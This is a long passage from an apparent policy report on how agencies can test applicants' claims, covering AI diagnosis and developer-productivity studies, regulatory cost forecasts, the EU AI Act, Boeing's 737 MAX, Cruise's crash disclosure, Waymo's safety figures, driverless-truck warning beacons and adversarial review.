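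A model can also score highly on final diagnoses while making mistakes on the way to them. Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 cases. All the models named the right disease more than 90% of the time but did poorly at differential diagnosis (listing the conditions a doctor should consider), according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey criticised a press release about a separate study in *Science* for saying that AI had beaten doctors in "emergency room decisions", when the model had only offered second opinions on the diagnosis and had not managed any patients.

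Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its assessments with those of physicians who examine the same patients independently. It has not given a start date. That study would measure how well the system performs in use, but not how much patients gain from it. To measure that, a hospital would have to randomly assign some patients to doctors who use the system and others to doctors who don't, then compare how the patients fare. An agency can allow such a trial without allowing general use.

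### Self-reported and measured productivity

Companies that sell AI to other businesses often support their claims with customers' estimates of the time they save. Customers may be sincere and still get this badly wrong, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced software developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

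The developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. This prevented them from using AI only on the easy tasks, which would have made it look more useful than it was. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown was uncertain, but the developers clearly had not saved a fifth of their time.

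The slowdown finding is out of date because AI tools have improved greatly since early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut working time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the developers who benefit most from AI are increasingly unwilling to work without it, and some refused to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis,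 tries to correct for the missing people and tasks. Even with assumptions that deliberately favour large gains, it estimates a speed-up of only about 20%. But nobody can measure how much AI helps developers who never took part, so their gains could be much greater.

An agency that wants a randomised comparison should ask for it early. Once most people depend on a product, few will agree to give it up for a study, and those who do will not be typical.

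Surveys are easier to run and produce much higher estimates. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

Gains in speed and value can differ because people take on new tasks when AI makes those tasks quick. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on one analysis. With AI, the researcher finishes the same analysis in one week and also builds charts that would have taken another 80 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher is three times as fast. But if the charts are worth a quarter as much as the analysis, the value of the week's work has risen by just 25%.

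Working three times as fast means taking two-thirds less time, far more than the 18% reduction in the second trial. Differences in people, tasks and tools must explain some of that gap, but there are signs that respondents also exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers that put their gain in value at tenfold or more. METR could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample may also favour enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

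Only the first trial compared measured and self-reported gains for the same people doing the same work. The developers overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. That figure comes from 16 people using obsolete tools, so an agency should not subtract 40 points from the gain reported in every survey. It would do better to ask the applicant for a sample of the work, or for records of how long similar jobs took before and after customers bought the product.

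National statistics are little help in judging a single product. Building data centres adds to GDP even if the computers never make anyone more productive, so a trade group can't use growth during a construction boom to show that AI helps its users. Weak national figures don't disprove a gain in one occupation either. If workers who produce 1% of national output doubled their output, the national total would rise by only about 1%.

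### Do regulations cost what people predict?

Companies that oppose a rule often say it will be ruinously expensive. In 1974, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed strict limits on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic that had caused liver cancer in factory workers. A study for the plastics industry estimated that the limits could do $65 billion or more in damage and eliminate about two million jobs. It assumed that factories would close because they could not meet the limits, but they met them for less than $300 million (McGarity and Ruttenberg, *Counting the Cost of Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, 2002).

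In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson looked for a pattern of errors by comparing predicted and actual costs for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. They counted an estimate as accurate if the actual cost was within 25% of it. Forecasters overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three. The other 11 estimates were roughly right or impossible to classify.

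The forecasts mostly came from government agencies, so the results don't show how much companies exaggerate. For rules from OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the estimated cost per factory or per tonne of pollution was often accurate, and when it was wrong, it was about as likely to be too low as too high. The larger errors were in predicting how much change the rules would bring about.

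For example, an agency might predict that 1,000 factories will each spend $1 million on filters, for a total of $1 billion. If 400 of them already have filters or ignore the rule, the actual total is $600 million. The agency predicted the cost per factory correctly but overestimated both the total cost and the benefit, because only 600 factories installed filters and became cleaner. An official who lowers a predicted cost because of the 2000 study should therefore check whether the predicted benefit needs lowering too.

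Unexpected inventions explained some of the other errors, especially under rules that let companies choose the cheapest way to reduce pollution. Harrington and colleagues also suggest that public comment pushes cost estimates up, because a company will complain if an agency's estimate is too low but has little reason to complain if it is too high.

Later studies also found that forecasts are often wrong, but are less clear about the direction of the errors. In 2005 the White House budget office compared predictions with outcomes for 47 federal rules. Agencies had overstated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 rules and understated it for 14, so on balance they had made the rules look slightly too good. When EPA economists re-examined a few of the agency's rules in the 2010s, they found signs that costs had been overestimated, but little data on what companies had paid. Researchers can study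 only the rules for which someone collected such data, and these may not be typical.

AI laws mostly require paperwork, testing and audits, so a financial reporting rule may be a closer comparison than a limit on a gas. After the Enron scandal, Congress required American public companies to assess their internal financial controls. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that this would cost an average company about $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, then surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, or about $3 million without the auditor's fee. The companies were unusually large and the association wanted a lighter rule, so the comparison exaggerates the error. But those facts are unlikely to account for the whole of a more than 30-fold difference, which is a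 reason not to assume that every predicted cost is too high.

### Two prices for the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its most expensive duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of these systems must check their data, keep detailed documentation and allow for human oversight. A study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that these duties could add as much as €29,277, or about 17%, to the cost of a system that takes €170,000 to develop.

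That July, the Center for Data Innovation published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, which said the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The centre belongs to a think tank that receives money from technology companies. The centre had applied the 17% from the Commission's own study to all AI spending. Three researchers involved with CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems.

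This objection is correct and removes most of the €31 billion. But the Commission's range was also a guess. In 2023, appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 business systems under the draft law. It judged 18% to be high-risk and could not decide about another 40%, so the true share in its sample was between 18% and 58%. The sample was not representative, and a share of systems is not quite the same as a share of spending, but the calculation shows how much the cost estimate depends on the share assumed to be high-risk.

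| Share of AI spending that is high-risk | Source of the share | Five-year cost at 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Center for Data Innovation | €31 billion |
| 58% | appliedAI, counting every unclear case | €18 billion |
| 18% | appliedAI, counting only clear cases | €5.6 billion |
| 10% | Middle of the Commission's range | €3.1 billion |

The 17% figure is disputed too. It describes a developer that does none of the required work already, and most developers would do some testing and documentation without a law. The Commission put the developer's cost at €6,000 to €7,000 for the same €170,000 system, or about 4%, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It separately listed human oversight, which would cost businesses using the system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The Commission had an interest in a low figure because it was defending its own proposal, and the Center for Data Innovation had an interest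 in a high one.

The centre also warned that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. The €400,000 figure is close to the CEPS study's highest estimate for setting up a quality management system (€330,000) plus a year of maintenance (€71,400). The warning could be realistic for a start-up, which may have no such system, even though the €31 billion total is not realistic. A medical device manufacturer probably has one already and would pay much less.

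Neither forecast has been properly tested. Lawmakers changed the act considerably before adopting it in 2024. The main high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, so researchers have little record of what companies have spent.

### What to ask about a benefit or cost figure

An agency should first ask what the figure is compared with. If a driverless truck company promises to cut freight costs by 30%, the agency should compare its trucks with those that carriers would otherwise run in the same years, which may have better driver assistance than today's. From a predicted compliance cost, the agency should subtract whatever the company would have spent anyway. When counting a law's benefits, it should likewise leave out those from tests that developers were already running.

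The regulator should also ask who would receive the promised benefit and who would bear the predicted cost. A carrier's savings may never reach its customers, and a compliance cost that is modest on average can put a few small companies out of business. Where workers are scarce, as in a county without a psychiatrist, the realistic alternative to an AI system may be no service at all, which makes even a mediocre system more valuable.

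If the applicant measured the benefit, or an opponent estimated the cost, the agency should get the underlying spreadsheet and change the assumptions one at a time. In the AI Act dispute, changing the assumed share of high-risk systems would have reduced the total cost estimate by as much as 90%. Officials don't need special knowledge of AI to do this.

The agency should check whether earlier forecasts by the same company, trade group or government office were accurate. Often nobody will know, because the forecasters never said exactly what they expected or by when. An agency can prevent this by requiring each side to state its prediction as a number with a date, and to name the records that would show whether it came true.

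## What happens when the applicant runs the safety tests?

Officials can recalculate a cost estimate themselves, but for safety tests they usually rely on the company's account. Regulators of aircraft and driverless vehicles have done this for years. The arrangement failed when Boeing and the robotaxi company Cruise withheld important facts. It works much better with Waymo, because outsiders can check many of its figures.

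### Boeing's change to the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia the following March, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres.

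The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but the law lets it appoint company employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. At the time of the crashes, Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised them. Early in the MAX project, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to these employees. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

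Boeing changed MCAS while this was going on. It originally worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not.

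Boeing's chief technical pilot had asked those training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed because they thought it would rarely operate in normal flight. That November, the pilot came across the expanded version in a simulator and told a colleague but not the FAA. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions. In a $2.5 billion settlement with prosecutors in 2021, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year.

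Boeing also had a worrying test result. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the outcome catastrophic, according to the House transportation committee's final report on the MAX (2020). Boeing's safety analysis assumed, as federal guidance allowed, that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

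An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents never assessed MCAS as a whole, so an FAA engineer could have read one of them carefully and still missed the danger.

The FAA shares some of the blame with Boeing. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months later.

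Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA their safety assessments of critical systems and report later changes, and face penalties if they knowingly fail to do so. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf. The agency also may not delegate decisions on new safety-critical features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

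The disclosure duty would have covered the 2016 change, and the check on assumptions the four-second assumption. But some FAA staff already knew about the change, so telling the agency is not enough unless the information reaches the people who decide. In 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with these employees, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

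### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, later found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which its software was designed to move the car out of traffic.

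Cruise met California's DMV the next day and played a video of the crash. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The department heard about it from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits to deploy cars and to test them without a driver. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

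Cruise said it had played the whole video. In January 2024 the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate, concluded that employees had meant to show officials the video instead of describing what happened, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm found no intention to deceive, but it also found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with regulators. The second finding is more persuasive than the first because it was bad for Cruise, the firm's client.

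The written evidence is clearer. Cruise left the dragging out of both reports that federal rules required, the first due within a day of the crash and the update after ten days. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to settle with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), $112,500 to California's utilities commission, and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report.

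These payments total about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors ended its robotaxi funding in December 2024. For a company of that size, the threat of losing permission to operate is a much stronger reason to be candid than the fines were.

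The footage up to the first stop mainly showed a human driver's mistake, and the software's mistake came in the part that was missing. If the DMV had automatically received the complete video and sensor log after every injury, it would not have mattered what Cruise chose to say in a meeting or how good the internet connection was.

### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, also writes its own safety analysis. Its latest comparison covers over 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It counts every crash its cars were involved in, whoever was at fault.

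There are so few serious crashes that chance could noticeably affect the result. In the figures up to March 2026, Waymo reported a 94% reduction, or 47 fewer serious crashes. That implies its cars had three, where human drivers would have had about 50. Because the count is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 82% to 99%. An earlier paper by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and had a much wider interval.

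| Type of crash | Miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 56.7 million | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Serious injury or worse | 221 million | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Any injury | 270 million | 82% | 79% to 84% |
| Injury, between vehicles at intersections | 56.7 million | 96% | 87% to 99% |

The intervals for 56.7 million miles come from the paper. The other two are calculated from Waymo's totals as if the human crash rate were known exactly, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

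The 2025 paper split the crashes into 11 types. Waymo says injury crashes fell by 92% for pedestrians and by 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists. This breakdown is useful to a regulator because a car could have a good average and still be bad at detecting cyclists.

#### Choosing the human drivers

All these percentages depend on how often human drivers would have crashed. Waymo estimates that rate from police crash records and traffic data for the areas where it operates. There is no comparison group of people who drove identical routes at the same time, although Quartz (2026) describes one. The benchmark is for surface streets. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile, so including them would lower the human rate and make the comparison unfair to Waymo if its cars seldom used them. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, because busy central districts have more crashes.

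A more important adjustment accounts for unreported crashes. Waymo has to report minor injury crashes that ordinary drivers may never mention to the police, so it raises the human crash rate using a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 73%, which is still large.

#### What outsiders can check

Waymo must report crashes to NHTSA under the same order that Cruise broke. NHTSA publishes the reports, usually with the date, city, worst injury and a short description. Waymo lists the report numbers so that anyone can match the reports to its totals, and it times its updates to follow the federal reporting schedule. Journalists at the newsletter Understanding AI have reviewed the most serious crashes and found that other road users caused most of them.

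The mileage is harder to check because Waymo supplies it, but only a very large overstatement would change the conclusion. Waymo's injury rate would match the human benchmark only if it had driven about 49 million miles while claiming 270 million. Some of its mileage also appears in reports to California regulators, and Waymo could lose a permit for giving them a false figure. To produce the 82% reduction by hiding crashes instead, Waymo would have to conceal about 840 injury crashes, most of them involving strangers with lawyers, insurers or hospital records.

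Although Waymo's employees wrote the analysis, an agency doesn't have to rely much on their honesty. It should spend its time on the benchmark, where reasonable people could make different choices.

#### The main criticisms

Analysts quoted by Quartz object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. This is a good reason not to apply the figures to a snowy highway or a 40-ton truck, but the objection does not undermine them for the streets where Waymo operates.

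Critics also point out that the average human driver is easy to beat, because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, partly addressed the point about old cars in a study of 25.3 million miles that it wrote with Waymo. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models. The claims data came from Swiss Re, so Waymo did not control both sides of the comparison. Whether to exclude drunk drivers depends on which trips robotaxis replace. The average driver is the right comparison if they replace the whole range of trips, but a regulator should compare them with professional taxi drivers if those are mainly who they replace.

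Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In 2025 the Austin school district reported that cameras on its buses had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses about 20 times, and Waymo recalled its software. None of those incidents would have appeared in an injury total.

### How many miles are enough?

People most want to prevent deaths, but deaths are too rare to measure quickly. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the think tank RAND, calculated how far driverless vehicles would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher.

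If a fleet causes deaths at a constant average rate, the chance that it has none is *e*^(−rate × miles). The chance falls to 5% when rate × miles is about 3. After a period with no deaths, the highest rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is therefore

3 ÷ miles driven.

The fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death for that limit to be 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If one person dies, it has to drive 435 million miles, and if two die, 578 million.

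Safe vehicles can easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe a 74% chance. A company that fails has to keep driving to show that its vehicles are safe, although the failure doesn't show that they are dangerous. To measure the death rate to within 20%, it would need about 8.8 billion miles, over which human drivers would cause around 96 deaths.

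Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but that does not settle the question. The calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Waymo did not cause that crash, but the company counts crashes regardless of fault when it compares its cars with human drivers, and deaths should be counted the same way. The figure of 1.09 also covers all American roads, including rural highways where Waymo does little driving.

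The evidence for trucks is far thinner. Aurora's driverless-capable trucks covered just over 500,000 miles in three months under a federal waiver. Even if nobody died, that mileage would rule out only a death rate above 600 per 100 million miles, about 550 times the human rate. California's million test miles would lower that limit only to 300.

#### What less serious crashes add

Less serious crashes happen more often, so they provide useful evidence much sooner. The injury rates for human drivers below come from Waymo's benchmark for its cities, and the death rate is national.

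| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 380 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 23 | 13 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |

A company that has driven a few million miles therefore has some evidence about injuries but no direct evidence about deaths. If the system prevents the same share of crashes at every level of severity, fewer injuries should also mean fewer deaths. That assumption is reasonable for Waymo because its reduction in serious crashes is at least as large as its reduction in injuries in general.

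It is riskier for a new type of vehicle. A driverless truck might avoid nearly all the small collisions that tired drivers have, but occasionally fail to detect a stopped car at 65 mph. In comments quoted by Land Line, OOIDA, the owner-operators' association, argues that ordinary road miles cannot rule out rare, severe crashes, and calls for scenario tests, safety cases and independent review in addition to road miles. OOIDA's members would compete with driverless trucks, but its argument is arithmetically sound. The 737 MAX, for example, flew for 17 months before its first fatal crash.

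If a company rewrites its pedestrian detection software after its cars have driven 200 million miles, those miles are weaker evidence about the new version. An agency should ask how many miles each major version has driven and which tests the company repeated after the change.

### The dispute over warning triangles

When a truck breaks down on an American highway, the driver must put out reflective triangles or flares within ten minutes. A truck with nobody aboard cannot do that, so Aurora and Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, asked to use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, opened their application for public comment in March 2023.

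The law allows an exemption only if it is likely to keep safety at least as high as the ordinary rule would. The companies therefore had to show that beacons probably warned other drivers as well as triangles did, not that stopped driverless trucks were safe in general.

Waymo and Aurora submitted two studies from 2022. Waymo had paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to test 48 drivers on a closed track. Aurora had parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and used sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. Aurora found that similar shares of drivers responded to beacons and triangles, with slightly more responding to the beacons overall.

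#### Why the agency refused

FMCSA rejected the application in December 2024. Its *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) gives several reasons, some about the request and others about the evidence.

The request covered every company with driverless trucks and would have allowed "any configuration of similar effectiveness", so the agency could not know what equipment it was approving. The companies also offered no evidence about how they would keep the beacons working after a power failure.

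The Aurora study contained only about 64 minutes of beacon testing, split among eight combinations of road shape and lighting. Beacons did slightly worse than triangles in five of the eight. Neither report described the weather. In both studies a person seems to have switched on the beacons, so neither showed that an automated truck would do it correctly.

On a curve in daylight, 9 of 12 drivers in the Waymo study noticed the truck when it had beacons, compared with 12 of 12 when it had triangles. FMCSA called this "significantly worse", which overstates the difference. With so few drivers, chance alone could produce a gap that large about one time in five. But the companies had the burden of proof, and such a small study could not show that the devices were equivalent either.

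The most important gap was that nobody tested a stopped truck without beacons or triangles. A large truck on the shoulder with its hazard lights flashing is already a warning. If drivers move over because they see the truck, they will react similarly whether it has beacons or triangles, even if neither device has any effect. Aurora could have added this comparison with about another hour of recording.

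The position of the beacons also matters. On an interstate, the farthest triangle stands 200 feet behind the truck, while a beacon on the cab of a 70-foot truck is at the front. A driver approaching at 65 mph takes almost three seconds to get from the triangle to the beacon. But beacons can start flashing at once, while the truck driver may need several minutes to put out triangles, which can also blow over.

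#### The same studies, a different answer

Aurora sued in January 2025, according to CDLLife's *Aurora granted exemption from reflective triangles for autonomous trucks*. That October, under a new administration, the agency granted a three-month waiver, which it later renewed.

The waiver fixed many of the problems with the original request. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) specifies the colour, brightness and height of the beacons and requires a backup power source. Trucks must operate mainly on interstates, where curves are gentler, and companies must report crashes within five days. Other companies can join only if they certify under penalty of perjury that they meet the conditions.

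The evidence about how drivers react still came from the same two studies. In an April 2026 letter to Aurora, FMCSA (2026) explained why it now found them good enough. It considered the beacons' disadvantage on straight roads immaterial, at less than 0.4%, and said trucks on interstates would seldom meet the curves and hills where visibility was a concern. It also said that nobody had established whether triangles improve safety. Without that information, it thought the studies reasonably supported the waiver.

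The first two arguments are fair. The third reverses the effect of missing evidence. In 2024 the agency held the lack of a test without any device against the companies, but in 2026 it counted the lack of evidence about triangles in their favour. The agency could defend this by saying that "likely" is a modest standard, and that it makes little sense to require a new device to match an old one of unknown value. But it could also have made the missing test a condition of the waiver, and the terms do not require that test.

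#### Ten hours of beacons

When Aurora applied for a five-year exemption in 2026, it could add experience from real operations. Over the first three months of the waiver, it ran 34 trucks, whose beacons flashed for nearly ten hours in total. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) repeats Aurora's statement that the beacons had no faults and that no truck was in a collision while stopped and using them.

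This is helpful evidence that the beacons switch on when they should, which the 2022 studies did not test. It provides almost no evidence about whether other drivers notice them. The 500,000 miles are irrelevant because the beacons work only when a truck is stopped. By the same calculation as for deaths, ten hours without a collision rules out only a rate above 0.3 an hour, or about one every three hours and 20 minutes. Trucks with triangles are presumably hit far less often than that. Aurora expected to have more than 200 trucks by the end of 2026, and possibly thousands within five years, so better data should come fairly soon.

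But the public may not see everything in the companies' reports. Under the 2025 waiver, companies can mark non-public information as confidential, and the agency will withhold it as far as the law allows. Anyone can look up Waymo's robotaxi crashes, but a researcher who wanted to know how often the beacons had failed might have to rely on Aurora's own account.

Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) reports that the application drew 364 comments, many from truck drivers who opposed it. OOIDA objected that the studies did not cover enough kinds of weather, road and lighting, much the same criticism the agency made in 2024. The magazine also reports that OOIDA wants regulators to wait until the technology is perfect, a standard that the law does not require and that triangles would not meet either.

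FMCSA granted the exemption from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) reports that the beacons must come on within five minutes, half the time the waiver allowed, and that companies must file annual reports. Each truck must stay within the conditions its company has validated it for, and may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. The agency concluded that Aurora's studies and test data, combined with these controls, ensured at least equivalent safety. It also stressed that drivers would no longer have to walk into traffic with triangles. In 2024 it had given that benefit little weight because the trucks would have no driver, but Aurora's new request also covered automated trucks with a person on board.

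The exemption covers only warning devices, and the federal government has not yet decided what a company must prove about the driving itself. In September 2026 the Department of Transportation published a strategy with plans for driverless-truck regulations and federal safety standards (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*). Congress was meanwhile considering a transport bill that would override state laws on driverless trucks (Fong, 2026, *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*). If the bill passes before the federal standards are ready, companies could escape state demands for safety evidence before federal ones replace them.

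## What does adversarial review find that ordinary review misses?

The federal trucking regulator found the flaws in the beacon studies by reading them closely. But close reading cannot reveal a test that a company left out, or a fault that appears only in its logs. In adversarial review, a critic whose job is to find what is wrong with the applicant's case has access to the underlying evidence. That access matters as much as the job, because a critic who sees only a summary has little evidence to examine.

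### How agencies organise it

In the simplest form of adversarial review, the agency reanalyses the company's raw data. It obtains the record of each patient or trip, along with the original test plan, and repeats the planned analysis. It then varies the company's choices, such as how to treat people who dropped out, to see whether the result holds. It also checks a sample of the data against the original notes, because reanalysing the coded data would not reveal that someone had coded a suicide attempt as a mood swing. The FDA reanalyses patient data for most new drugs, whereas European regulators have mostly relied on the companies' own analyses.

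An advisory committee brings in outside experts. The agency and the company present the evidence in public, and the experts question both and then vote on questions the agency has written. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote.

A contested hearing is more like a trial. The applicant files written testimony from named witnesses. Opponents send the applicant questions and document requests, which it must answer, and then file their own testimony. Lawyers cross-examine the witnesses under oath, the applicant files a rebuttal, and the agency bases its decision on that record. American states use such hearings to decide what electricity companies may build and charge.

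The people who will pay for a bad decision are often missing from these hearings. A decision that costs a million households $100 each would cost them $100 million in total, but no single household would spend $500,000 on lawyers and forecasters to avoid losing $100. Many states therefore fund a public advocate, an office that argues on customers' behalf.

An agency can also assign someone to attack a safety case. The reviewer asks what would make each claim in it false. If a company claims that its truck can stop in time on wet roads, the reviewer might ask about worn tyres, a dirty sensor or heavier rain than the company tested. The company can then produce evidence or narrow the claim, and the official who decides sees every objection it leaves unanswered.

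Without such a reviewer, a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and another company, QinetiQ, was supposed to check it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open", and that QinetiQ had endorsed the work without reading the reports. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

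### Why pay two people to disagree?

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two people paid to argue opposite sides may find more evidence than one neutral investigator hired to look for evidence on both. The paper assumes that the agency cannot see how hard anyone searches, so the agency can reward people only according to its eventual decision.

Suppose an agency is running a small pilot of driverless trucks. It will expand the pilot if it sees only favourable evidence, end it if it sees only unfavourable evidence, and otherwise leave it unchanged. A search for either kind of evidence costs $12,000 and has a 40% chance of finding something.

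If the agency pays a neutral investigator a bonus for any change to the pilot, searching one side gives the investigator a 40% chance of the bonus. Searching both raises that only to 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because finding evidence on both sides leaves the pilot unchanged. The bonus would have to be $150,000 to make the second search worthwhile. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the second would add nothing, so no bonus would be large enough. An investigator who has already found something on one side has even more reason to stop, because finding evidence on the other side would lose the bonus.

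Now suppose the agency pays one advocate a bonus if it expands the pilot and another a bonus if it ends the pilot. If both advocates search, each has a 24% chance of winning (0.4 × 0.6), compared with zero for an advocate who doesn't search while the other does, so a $50,000 bonus is enough to motivate each to search. On average, the two advocates together cost the agency $24,000, compared with $72,000 for the neutral investigator.

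The advantage of adversarial review shrinks if the agency can check the work directly, for example by reading the investigator's logs, because it can then pay one person for searching well. Advocates have a reason to hide whatever helps the other side. Suppose a truck company knows its sensors fail in heavy rain, and a group of rival carriers knows its drivers crash more often than the public records show. Neither can find the other's secret, so the agency learns neither fact unless it makes both sides hand over their records.

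A poorly funded opponent causes a different problem, because its failure to find a fault is only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose the agency thinks a product is as likely as not to have a serious hidden fault. If the opponent had an 80% chance of finding any such fault and finds none, the probability of a fault drops to 17%. If the opponent can afford only a superficial look, with a 10% chance of finding the fault, the probability drops only to 47%. An agency should therefore find out what an opponent was able to examine before it takes reassurance from a lack of findings.

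A sympathetic reviewer can hurt a company's chances of approval, even though the company may prefer one. *The Perils of Friendly Oversight* (Gerardi, Grillo and Monzón, 2022) shows that this happens when tougher scrutiny would easily have persuaded the proposer to work harder on the proposal and the decision maker does not much like the status quo.

### What the full reports on Tamiflu showed

Governments stockpiled the flu drug Tamiflu partly because they believed it kept people out of hospital. A 2003 article by Kaiser and colleagues had pooled ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche, and reported 59% fewer hospital admissions among infected patients. Cochrane's reviewers relied on this article until 2009, when the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi pointed out that eight of the ten trials had never been published in full. The reviewers spent about four years obtaining Roche's clinical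 study reports. Such reports can run to thousands of pages and include the trial plan and the forms that doctors filled in.

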